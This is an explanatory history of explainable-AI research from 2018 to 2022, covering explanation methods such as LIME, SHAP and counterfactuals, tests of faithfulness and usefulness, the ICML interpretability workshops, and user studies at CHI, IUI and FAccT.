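# How explainable-AI workshops turned to user studies and human-centered explanation, 2018–2022

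## What explanations of a model are and how they can be tested

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1980s, which were programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, and revived in the 2010s along with machine learning. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, and a large neural network contains millions of fitted numbers. Nobody chose those numbers individually, so even the engineers who trained the network usually cannot tell from them why it gave a particular output. An explanation method is a procedure that produces information meant to show a person why a model gave the output it did.

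Between 2018 and 2022, some of this research moved from workshops at machine-learning conferences to venues for human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Researchers also began to test explanations on people. In many of these tests, explanations did not help users predict a model's output, make better decisions or catch the model's mistakes. How to interpret such a result depends on which explanation the researchers showed, whom they showed it to and what they measured.

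A workshop is a small meeting, lasting about a day, attached to a large conference. Its organizers publish a call listing the topics they want, then select from the short papers submitted, many of which are early versions of work that later appears in full. Workshops are therefore useful for learning what a field's members currently care about, but less so for learning what the field has established. The 2017 call for the *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists ten topics, most of them kinds of model or technique, such as rule learning and the interpretation of deep neural networks. Only one, the psychology of human concept learning, is plainly about people. The organizers wanted models whose predictions people such as doctors, judges and business executives could trust and use safely.

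### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans and uses it to score a new applicant. She earns £30,000 a year, has missed three payments on earlier debts and has held the same job for ten years. Her score falls below the bank's cutoff, so the bank turns her down, and she wants to know why.

The bank could answer easily if its model were simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a sum in which each detail of the application adds or subtracts points. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper for that year's WHI workshop, the credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of this kind, and gave interpretability as a reason. Lipton's strict test of readability, which he calls simulatability, is whether a person can take the input and the model's numbers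 and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Later experimenters use the word more loosely for how well a person can predict a model's output. A model's type does not guarantee that it passes Lipton's test. A weighted sum with thousands of terms fails, as does a very deep decision tree (a branching series of questions), while a compact neural network might do better than either.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions like the bank should build a readable model from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a released person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. Rudin claims that readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes chiefly for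 data like a loan form, where each entry means something by itself. She grants that readability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks designers can build in some of it without losing accuracy.

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that wasn't built to be readable. A bank that keeps such a model needs this kind of explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still divides the field into models built to be readable and post-hoc explanations. Many post-hoc methods use feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

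Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the attribution method LIME. Applied to the loan, it makes thousands of altered copies of the application, runs the bank's model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

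where $f$ is the bank's model, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the application $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is how complicated $g$ is. The applicant would see a few lines: low income and missed payments counted against her, the long employment counted for her. The list holds only for applications close to hers. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model bends sharply even in that neighborhood, there may be no faithful list of this form to find.

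SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also gives each feature a number for one prediction, but it uses game theory to calculate the numbers. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes this as a game in which the features are players and the prediction is the payout to share among them. The features share the difference between this prediction and the average one. If the average applicant scores 70 and this applicant scores 40, the shares must add up to −30, for example −25 for income, −15 for missed payments and +10 for the steady job. Each feature's share is the average change in the score when that feature is added, across all the orders in which the features could be added.

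For an image classifier, the same kind of scoring produces a saliency map, an image showing which pixels mattered. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one by taking the derivative of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Rudin objects that such maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for one photograph of a dog look nearly the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

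Other methods give the applicant a rule or a similar case instead of a list of scores. Anchor, one of five methods that Hase and Bansal (2020) tested on people in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, looks for a condition that almost guarantees the result. For instance, it might find that the model nearly always turns down applicants who earn under £35,000 and have missed more than two payments. A prototype method shows the applicant a past case that resembles hers and had the same outcome. In Hase and Bansal's version, the model classifies each input by its nearest prototype, so the comparison is part of the computation. But nearness is measured inside the network, and the applicant may see little resemblance.

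A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use almost the same loan example, in which the bank refused because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have agreed at £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that works, but there can be several such explanations, and the smallest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter. Writing with European data-protection law in mind, Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They argued that none of these aims requires conveying the model's internal logic, which they thought extremely hard to explain to a layperson. LIME, Anchor and counterfactuals all work from inputs and outputs alone.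 Saliency maps use the network's internals to compute the derivative, but the user still sees only a score for each piece of the input.

### Faithful to the model, useful to a person

The applicant might wonder whether the reasons on her list are true of the bank's model, and whether the list is useful to her. The first question is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and complain that many researchers conflate the two.

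Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that an explanation can help its users while being false. A model labels texts, and a heat map marks the words that supposedly mattered. The map highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users perform better because they believe the outputs with sensible-looking maps and doubt the others, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the example is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect. They conclude that users' performance can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation.

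Conversely, a printout of every number in the bank's network, with the arithmetic, would describe the model perfectly, but the applicant could do nothing with it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even with a weighted sum, a user who can inspect every weight still cannot see why the model made a prediction once hundreds or thousands of features matter.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without being faithful to the model. Rudin's example is a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could predict the first one's outputs fairly well from race, and the resulting explanation would be "because they are black". She thinks ProPublica journalists made this mistake when they fitted a linear model to COMPAS and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

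Researchers can test faithfulness without users, within limits. One test erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. In another, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so the features that mattered were known, and LIME recovered over 90 percent of them. That is good evidence for small, readable classifiers but weaker evidence for a large neural network, where nobody knows in advance which features matter. Testing faithfulness remains an open problem, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

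Rudin agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because it would then be the model itself. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg instead want faithfulness judged by degree, with methods for telling on which tasks or inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Their approach seems better where such methods exist, because a one-in-ten error rate does much less harm to users who know where the errors fall. In 2020, they still described finding such methods as a challenge for the field.

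### Why explain at all, and three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that many systems need no explanation. Machines sort mail by postal code without one, because errors have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. They argue that explanation becomes necessary when the goal is incomplete, meaning that nobody can specify it in full. For example, a bank may want a fair model but cannot list every form of unfairness in advance, so it cannot just have a computer optimize fairness and check the score. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify.

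One of their examples is safety. For a complex task, nobody can list every situation in which a system may fail, so testing is incomplete, and an explanation might expose a fault that the tests missed. Another example is an algorithm that optimizes a stand-in for the real goal, such as a clinical system that controls cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. Their sources on safety include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. Concern about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective was among the stated reasons for interpretability in 2017.

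The same paper sorts tests of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. For example, the bank's own loan officers handle applications, and the researcher checks whether explanations help them find more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much a human-written explanation would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so the researcher can recruit lay participants at lower cost and in larger numbers. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a made-up applicant (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation). In Hase and Bansal's version of counterfactual simulation, people instead saw the changed input and predicted the new output. Functionally-grounded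 evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list.

Each level takes less effort than the one before and provides less evidence about the bank. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider the last level suitable mainly for kinds of model that earlier experiments with people have already validated, or for methods too immature to test on people. They left open which features of a real task a simplified one must keep, and researchers later tested whether such proxy tasks predict real decisions. Most researchers kept to the less demanding levels. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier review in which only about 20 percent of projects evaluating explanations involved human subjects.

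### Miller's critique

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argued in *Explainable AI* (2017) that AI researchers were building explanations to suit their own idea of a good one, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what someone unfamiliar with it needs. They adapted the argument from Alan Cooper's book on software design, *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames bad software on programmers who design for themselves.

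Miller and colleagues took their evidence from the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organizers had invited people to send in relevant papers, so the list showed what the community valued. Miller and colleagues had contributed nothing to it. Of the 23 papers listed, they set aside one survey of psychology and judged five others off topic. Of the remaining 17, 11 cited no research on how people explain things to one another, and only one derived its algorithm from such research. Fourteen of the 17 had something to evaluate, and ten of those reported no data from studies of human behavior. The sample is very small, and Miller and colleagues call it illustrative. They also acknowledge an oddity in their scoring, which gave the LIME paper a zero for its use of social science even though it reported several experiments with people.

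Miller's longer survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to identify what researchers were missing. People ask contrastive questions. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused them but accepted their neighbor, and if the neighbor earns the same, income doesn't explain the different decisions. People want one or two causes rather than a complete list, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, which a good explainer adapts to what the listener already believes. Miller also presented the argument to designers in an invited talk at the workshop *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018).

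The case for consulting this literature is strong, but its findings can conflict with the goal of faithfulness. Miller and colleagues themselves report that people disproportionately prefer simple explanations to more likely ones, and suggest that simple explanations may be more useful when the aim is to establish trust. A method tuned to that preference could become more persuasive but less accurate. Herman (2017) addressed this danger in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, which distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warns that evaluation could build people's cognitive biases into the explanations.

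### The parts of a user study

A user study records what people do or report when they work with a model or its explanations. The researcher prepares several versions of the set-up, called conditions. In a loan study, some participants might see only the application, others the application and the model's score, and others an explanation as well. To measure the benefit of the explanation, the researcher compares the third group with the second, because a comparison with the first would also include the benefit of the score. The researcher assigns people to conditions at random, because the most diligent participants might otherwise all choose the explanations, which could skew the results.

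An early experiment shows why the baseline is needed. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, then the same ten with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations probably caused most of this large change, but every student saw them, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from the effect of seeing the same pictures twice. Hase and Bansal measured each participant's accuracy before and after explanations, so practice could also have affected their results.

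The choice of measure matters as much. Behavioral measures record how often participants correctly predict the model's output, catch its errors or make good decisions, while ratings record their opinions, such as how clear they found an explanation. In the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations tended to raise people's sense of understanding, but the results for measured understanding were mixed.

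Participants are often crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. They are cheap and numerous, and they are adequate for some questions. Ribeiro and colleagues used them to judge which words should matter in telling Christian from atheist texts, which takes only basic knowledge of religion. For the wolf test, they recruited graduate students because they wanted people who knew what a spurious correlation is. Doctors and loan officers cost even more, and studies with them tend to be small. Small studies can miss real effects. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, across ten conditions, and the margin of error on the change in accuracy ranged from about plus or minus 8 to 13 percentage points, so a method that raised accuracy by five points would probably have produced a null result.

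## The ICML workshops on human interpretability, 2016–2020

WHI met at ICML in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020, and merged with another workshop for 2019 only. The machine-learning researchers Been Kim of Google Brain, Kush Varshney of IBM and Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge helped run every edition from 2017 on. The word "human" was in the title from the start, but at first it meant that people should be able to read a model, not that researchers should test models or explanations on people. Few at the workshop ran such tests at that stage.

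### New York and Sydney

The first workshop took place in New York on June 23, 2016. According to the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), the invited speakers were Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach. Athey is an economist, and Feldman is a psychologist who studies how people learn concepts. Concept learning was the only topic about people in the 2017 call.

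The speakers at the 2017 workshop in Sydney all came from machine learning. The *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) list them as Tony Jebara, Pang Wei Koh and David Sontag. ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017) lists Jebara, Bernhard Schölkopf, Kim and Varshney as panelists and Weller as moderator. The proceedings, edited by Kim, Malioutov and colleagues (2017), contain nine papers. Going by the titles, eight present a method, a dataset or a formal definition, one discusses the motivations for transparency, and none reports an experiment on people.

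Amit Dhurandhar and others at IBM proposed the formal definition, which measures how interpretable a procedure is by how well a "target model" performs on a specific task. The target model can be a person or another machine, so researchers could satisfy the most precise definition offered at the workshop without involving a human.

Kim also gave a tutorial at the 2017 conference, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), based largely on the pair's paper about levels of testing. One example is a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk, because doctors consider asthmatic patients high-risk and treat them aggressively, so more of them survive. A hospital that relied on the model might give these patients less care, but a doctor who could read the rule would probably see the mistake at once. The example is a good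 argument for readable models, but it takes an experiment to find out whether doctors really do notice such rules.

Some of the organizers also had ties to AI safety research. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists Weller as an organizer of WHI and of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, which met the next day. His co-organizers there included Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

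### The 17 papers of 2018

The third edition met in Stockholm on July 14, 2018. Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018), in *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, list 17 papers. Sorted by title, they look like this:

| What the paper offers | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A new method | 7 | Neural decision trees; contrastive explanations; explanation by perturbing data; counterfactuals in plain sentences; diverse rules; models of knowledge bases; discovery in image collections |
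| A property of explanations | 4 | Robustness; a benchmark for attribution methods; the mathematics of noisy saliency maps; the right neighborhood for a local explanation |
| A position, framework or theory | 3 | Who needs interpretability; AI in education; a theoretical reason for wanting interpretability |
| A case study | 2 | Fraud detection; electrocardiograms |
| Human behavior | 1 | Stated accuracy and trust |

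Titles are a rough guide. The electrocardiogram paper and the one on neighborhoods could both count as methods papers, and a methods paper may include a small user test that its title doesn't mention. Still, only one paper in 17 is about human behavior.

The four papers on properties of explanations show that researchers at WHI were already checking whether explanations were trustworthy. They mainly used computational tests, which Doshi-Velez and Kim would call functionally-grounded evaluation. The invited speakers included Rudin, who talked about algorithms for readable models, and the visualization researchers Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg.

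### Stated accuracy and trust

An extended abstract by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach reported the only experiment on people. Wallach had been an invited speaker in 2016. The full version of the abstract, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, received an honorable mention the next year at CHI 2019, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

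Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ask how people interpret a claim that a model is, say, 90 percent accurate. Users often have little other information for judging a model. Developers calculate the accuracy figure on held-out data, meaning examples they kept aside during training. The model may do worse in use because real cases can differ from those examples.

In the first experiment, 1,994 American crowdworkers made predictions about 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read who the two people were, what one of them wanted in a partner and how that person had rated the other. They guessed whether that person wanted to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy, and the others read that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent. Some participants in each group earned ten cents per correct answer on top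 of a flat $1.50.

Every group saw the same dates and the same predictions, so the quality of the model's advice couldn't explain any difference between the groups. To do this without lying to participants, the researchers trained four models that had the four stated accuracies on 500 other speed daters but made identical predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment.

They measured trust by behavior as well as by ratings. The agreement fraction is the share of all dates on which a participant's final answer matched the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the model's answer. Someone who first disagreed with the model on 8 of 20 dates, switched on 2 of them and kept their other answers would have an agreement fraction of 0.7 and a switch fraction of 0.25. The switch fraction is the better measure of the model's influence,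 since people can agree with a model by coincidence.

In the first half of the experiment, people who had read that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more than the other groups did, but stated accuracy accounted for only 3.6 percent of the variation between participants in agreement and 6.1 percent in switching. After 20 dates, participants saw a screen with their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80 percent. The effect of stated accuracy was still detectable after that, but it fell to 0.7 percent of the variation in agreement and 1.4 percent in switching. The bonus made no detectable difference in either half.

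The second experiment, with 757 new participants, changed what people saw at the halfway point. If the model had got all 20 dates right, its stated accuracy (now either 60 or 90 percent) still affected behavior afterward. If it had got only 55 percent right, Yin and colleagues found no significant effect, although they had predicted one before collecting the data. A third experiment, with 1,042 participants, used stated accuracies of 50 and 90 percent, and the effect appeared even when the model did badly. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between stated accuracies in the second experiment was too small for the effect to show in a sample of that size. In the third experiment, people also followed a model more after seeing it do well, whatever its stated accuracy.

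A further analysis of the first experiment suggests that people compared the model's accuracy with their own rather than with its stated accuracy. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the model in the first half. In all ten conditions, agreement with the model rose after the feedback, even where the model had fallen short of its stated 95 percent. This pattern did not hold for people in the second experiment who had read that the model was 90 percent accurate and then saw it score 55 percent. Even those who had done worse than the model did not clearly trust it more. Yin and colleagues suggest having users make their own predictions before they rely on a model, so that they learn how accurate they are. They also warn that the results may not carry over to experts or to high-stakes settings, such as a doctor's life-and-death decisions.

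Later work supports the main finding but casts some doubt on its practical use. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affect people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in individual predictions does. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to help people understand an accuracy figure. People could understand the figure better and still not rely on the system more appropriately.

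Participants in the 2019 experiments saw no explanations of the predictions. Yin and colleagues regarded this as a strength. They thought interpretability research had focused too much on "model internals", meaning both a model's inner workings and how it maps inputs to outputs. They wanted more experiments on other parts of the process, such as evaluation and deployment. Their study is therefore part of the turn toward users, but it can't show whether explanations help.

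### Interpretable to whom?

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) proposed to the same workshop a way to think about users without an experiment. They argue that whether a system is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it. They define an explanation as information a system provides about the cause of its output, and an interpretation as the understanding someone gains from it. Interpretability is how far that person gains the information and can use it. The same list of reasons could therefore be interpretable to a loan officer but not to an applicant.

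They distinguish six roles, which one person can combine. A lender that uses a model to assess applicants is one of their six scenarios:

| Role | In the loan case | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's developers or an outside company | To improve the system, for example its accuracy, fairness or safety |
| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
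| Executors | Senior staff who set the rules for lending | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To know the reasons, and to challenge or change the decision |
| Data-subjects | Past applicants | To know how their data affects the system |
| Examiners | Financial regulators or an ombudsman | To test, audit or investigate the system |

The roles differ in how much they need transparency, which Tomsett and colleagues define as information about a system's internal workings and training data. Creators need it along with explanations. Operators need it only if knowing the internals helps them ask the system better questions, and executors who don't operate the system themselves will probably gain little from it. Data-subjects need transparency alone, because they never see the outputs. On this account, model internals are most clearly useful to builders in their own work.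 Tomsett and colleagues include safety among the things builders may want to improve, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and also make it part of an examiner's job.

People in these roles also have different interests, so one explanation can't serve them all. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may worry that applicants will game a system they understand too well. In another scenario, a military system helps identify a target, who would want to know how to avoid being recognized and shot.

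Tomsett and colleagues arrived at the roles by discussing scenarios and reading earlier papers, without interviewing anyone. The scheme left them unsure about some cases. They disagreed, for instance, about who the executor is when a system recommends a treatment, because the doctor acts on the advice but the patient has the final say. The same five researchers soon extended the argument to the research community itself. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) attribute the lack of agreement about what "explainable" means to several communities having different concerns.

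Three years later, at CHI, *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh et al., 2021) criticized schemes of this kind for conflating a person's role, expertise and needs. An auditor may want to inspect individual predictions as closely as a developer does, despite knowing much less about machine learning. The paper also calls the roles too coarse and static, even though most schemes allow one person to hold several. The criticism seems right for anyone designing an explanation, who needs to know what a particular auditor understands. The six roles work well enough for the more basic purpose of noticing that applicants and past customers exist.

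### The merger of 2019 and the call of 2020

WHI and a workshop on interactive data analysis combined to run ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning* (2019), or HILL. Kim, Varshney and Weller were among its organizers, and the workshop's page counts it as the fourth WHI. About half the topics came from WHI's earlier list. Others widened "human" to include people who take part in the learning process, and concerned systems that learn from people as they go or help them prepare data.

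The afternoon included an hour of contributed talks on interpretability. After a break, the workshop held a 75-minute discussion of California's Senate Bill 10, a law that would have replaced cash bail with pretrial risk assessments. The invited participants, Solon Barocas and Peter Eckersley, both worked on the social effects of technology.

The two workshops separated again in 2020. ICML lists a second HILL that year without any of the WHI organizers, and it hosted another in 2021. WHI held its fifth edition online on July 17, 2020, with the usual three organizers and four new ones, including Dhurandhar and Alice Xiang of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil-society groups together.

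The ICML (2020) call announces a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice". The organizers asked for applications, requirements and tools for specific people, naming lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals. Three years earlier, they had mentioned doctors, judges and executives only as people who would benefit from readable models. The invited speakers changed too. They included Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School; Li Xuchun of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates that country's banks; Wachter, whose paper on counterfactual explanations drew on data-protection law; Doshi-Velez; and the statistician Donald Rubin.

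The list of topics changed much less. All ten from ICML's 2017 page are still there, most of them word for word, including the one on verifying, diagnosing and debugging systems. The organizers added three, on experience with deploying interpretability at scale, transparent models for auditing, and interdisciplinary work on transparency. They also expanded "visual analytics" to "visual analytics of model innards", which if anything made the inside of the model more prominent. Experiments on users are not among the 13 topics, though a researcher could have submitted such a study under the practical theme or the psychology of concept learning.

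This suggests that the turn toward users was gradual, at least at WHI. By 2020 the organizers had a clearer idea of whom interpretability was for, but they kept the old technical agenda and gave no more prominence in their call to experiments on what those people could do with an explanation. Even the short description on ICML's page repeats the 2017 remark that this was "a very exciting time to study interpretable machine learning".

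ICML lists related workshops at the same conference. The organizers of one, on extending explainable AI, wanted explanations better structured for people and new ways to improve and verify models. Another, on participatory machine learning, was meant to give people affected by a system a say in its design. WHI seems to have ended with the fifth edition. From 2021, human-centered explanation had its own workshops at CHI and later at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference.

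## Explanation research at IUI, FAccT and CHI

While WHI was still running, three conferences outside mainstream machine learning were taking up research on explanation. CHI, where Yin and colleagues published their full paper on stated accuracy, covers all of human-computer interaction (HCI). IUI, the conference on intelligent user interfaces, covers research where HCI and AI overlap. FAccT, called FAT* until 2020, covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computer systems.

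IUI, FAccT and CHI reward different kinds of work. ACM IUI's 2018 call for papers, *CfPs*, includes topics such as recommender systems, the prediction of user behavior, and interfaces that respond to speech or gaze. A typical submission therefore combines an AI technique with something a person can use. FAccT also seeks work in law and social science. CHI accepts papers without a new algorithm, as it did with Yin and colleagues, if they add to what is known about people and technology. A paper that presents a new explanation method with good benchmark scores but involves no users would fit better at ICML than at CHI.

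### A citation map of the field

In April 2018, CHI researchers Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) mapped this divide in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, using citations in the literature on explanation. They combined 104 papers they already considered formative with 261 from a keyword search and removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 289 core papers. They then used Google Scholar to find 12,412 later papers that cite the core ones. On the map, two core papers lie close together when many later papers cite both, so a cluster represents work that the same researchers tend to read. Abdul and colleagues found 28 clusters and grouped them into nine communities, ranging from early expert systems to the psychology of explanation.

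The largest and most central region of Abdul and colleagues' map of the literature covers intelligent and context-aware systems, such as recommenders, software agents and smart homes. Researchers in this area strongly emphasized testing with real users. Interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness were developing mostly on their own, and their researchers seemed to check their work mainly on commonly available datasets. Recent interpretability research had few connections even to older work on explaining expert systems. Abdul and colleagues also used software to sort the words of abstracts and citing paragraphs into topics, and found little sign that recent interpretability research drew on cognitive psychology.

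HCI researchers had shown that explanations can help users, but with simple models such as naïve Bayes, a classifier that just combines the evidence from each feature. Real applications often need more complicated models, and research on those generally involved few users. The clusters on interaction design were also far from the relevant theory in computer science and psychology.

The map depends somewhat on the choices of Abdul and colleagues, HCI researchers who argued that HCI should take the lead. They picked more than a quarter of the initial papers themselves and drew the cluster boundaries by eye, although an automatic method gave largely the same grouping. Recent papers had also had little time to be cited alongside older ones, so interpretable machine learning may look isolated partly because it was new. Still, the difference in how the two sides tested their work doesn't depend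 on where the cluster boundaries are drawn, and it matches WHI's 2018 program.

Researchers were testing explanations on people before 2018. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which people received answers to one of several questions about a system, such as why it did something, why it didn't do something else, or what it would do if the input changed. Every type of answer improved people's performance compared with no explanation. Around 2018, more researchers began running such studies on machine-learning models and on methods from machine-learning conferences.

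### Workshops at IUI and sessions at FAT*

Brian Lim of the National University of Singapore, who worked on the citation map, also helped organize the first workshop on Explainable Smart Systems (ExSS), at IUI in Tokyo in March 2018. His co-organizers were Alison Smith of Decisive Analytics Corporation and Simone Stumpf of City, University of London. The announcement, ACM IUI's *IUI 2018 Workshop on Explainable Smart Systems*, gives clinical decision support, personalized recommendations and machine-learning classifiers as examples of systems that users find hard to understand. Among the open problems it lists is "when and how to provide an explanation to a user", a question about interaction that an explanation method alone cannot answer.

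Besides a keynote and poster panels, the day included group activities, because the organizers wanted academics and companies to work out concrete approaches together. The papers included "The Design and Validation of an Intuitive Confidence Measure" by Jasper van der Waa, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Mark Neerincx, according to the bibliography dblp. The workshop returned the next year, when *ExSS* (2019) called the first edition "very successful". By 2023 it had become TExSS (Transparency and Explanations in Smart Systems). Kleanthous (2023), in *ACM IUI 2023 Workshop*, circulated a call with the theme "Responsible, Explainable AI for Inclusivity and Trust", which would have suited FAccT almost as well.

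FAT* was in only its third year when it met in Barcelona in January 2020. The program, published by ACM FAT* (2020), describes separate selection committees for computer science, for the social sciences and humanities, and for law. It lists 69 papers in 15 sessions. Two of the sessions, with five papers each, were on explainability:

| Concern, judging by title | Papers |
|---|---|
| New or adapted explanation methods | Diverse counterfactuals; contrastive explanations for retail forecasts; explaining programs that rank texts; explaining predictions from medical records |
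| Standards and assumptions | Fact sheets for assessing explanation methods; hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations; why robustness matters |
| Law | Layered explanations under European data-protection law |
| Use in organizations | Deep learning in clinical decisions; explainable machine learning in deployment |

Methods are again the largest group, but make up less than half. In the paper on hidden assumptions, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out a disconnect between a model's features and real-world actions, according to Keane and colleagues. Telling a rejected applicant to earn £15,000 more assumes that she can, and that nothing else relevant about her will change when she does. A researcher can notice this problem without an experiment, but must think about the applicant's life as well as the model.

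Some of the same people attended both kinds of meeting. Adrian Weller, Alice Xiang and Peter Eckersley all helped write the deployment paper. Weller and Xiang organized WHI that summer, and Eckersley had discussed California's bail law at the merged workshop in 2019.

No title in the two explainability sessions mentions an experiment on users. The best-known experiment of this kind at the conference was in a session called "Values". In it, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested whether explanations help people judge when to trust a model. But a paper can include a user test without mentioning it in the title. Keane and colleagues, for example, list a 2020 paper by Ana Lucic, who presented the retail work, among those that tested a counterfactual method on people.

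### Asking the people who build AI products

In 2020, two groups used interviews to find out which explanations people want, whereas experiments compare explanations the researcher has already chosen.

Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners who worked on AI products. Their paper, *Questioning the AI*, appeared at CHI 2020. The designers were a good choice because they spend their time learning what users of a product need, although this makes their evidence about users secondhand. To prompt them, Liao and her colleagues prepared a "question bank", a list of questions that a user might ask about an AI system. It extends earlier HCI work by Lim and others on the questions people put to intelligent systems. For the loan applicant, it might read:

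| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | What applications did the bank train the model on? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? |
| How | What does the model generally look at? |
| Why | Why did it turn me down? |
| Why not | Why didn't it give me a smaller loan instead? |
| What if | What would it do if I had missed only one payment? |
| How to change the result | What would I have to do to get the loan? |

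LIME and SHAP address the "why" question, and counterfactual methods address the last one. The data and performance questions need plain documentation, and no algorithm that explains single predictions will answer them. A technically good explanation can therefore disappoint users because it may answer a question they didn't ask. The bank does not show how much any particular answer would help them, and finding that out takes an experiment.

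For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people in industry who worked with machine-learning models. They asked how practitioners dealt with interpretability while planning, building and using their models, rather than starting from a list of questions. The paper appeared in the journal that publishes work from CSCW, another HCI conference.

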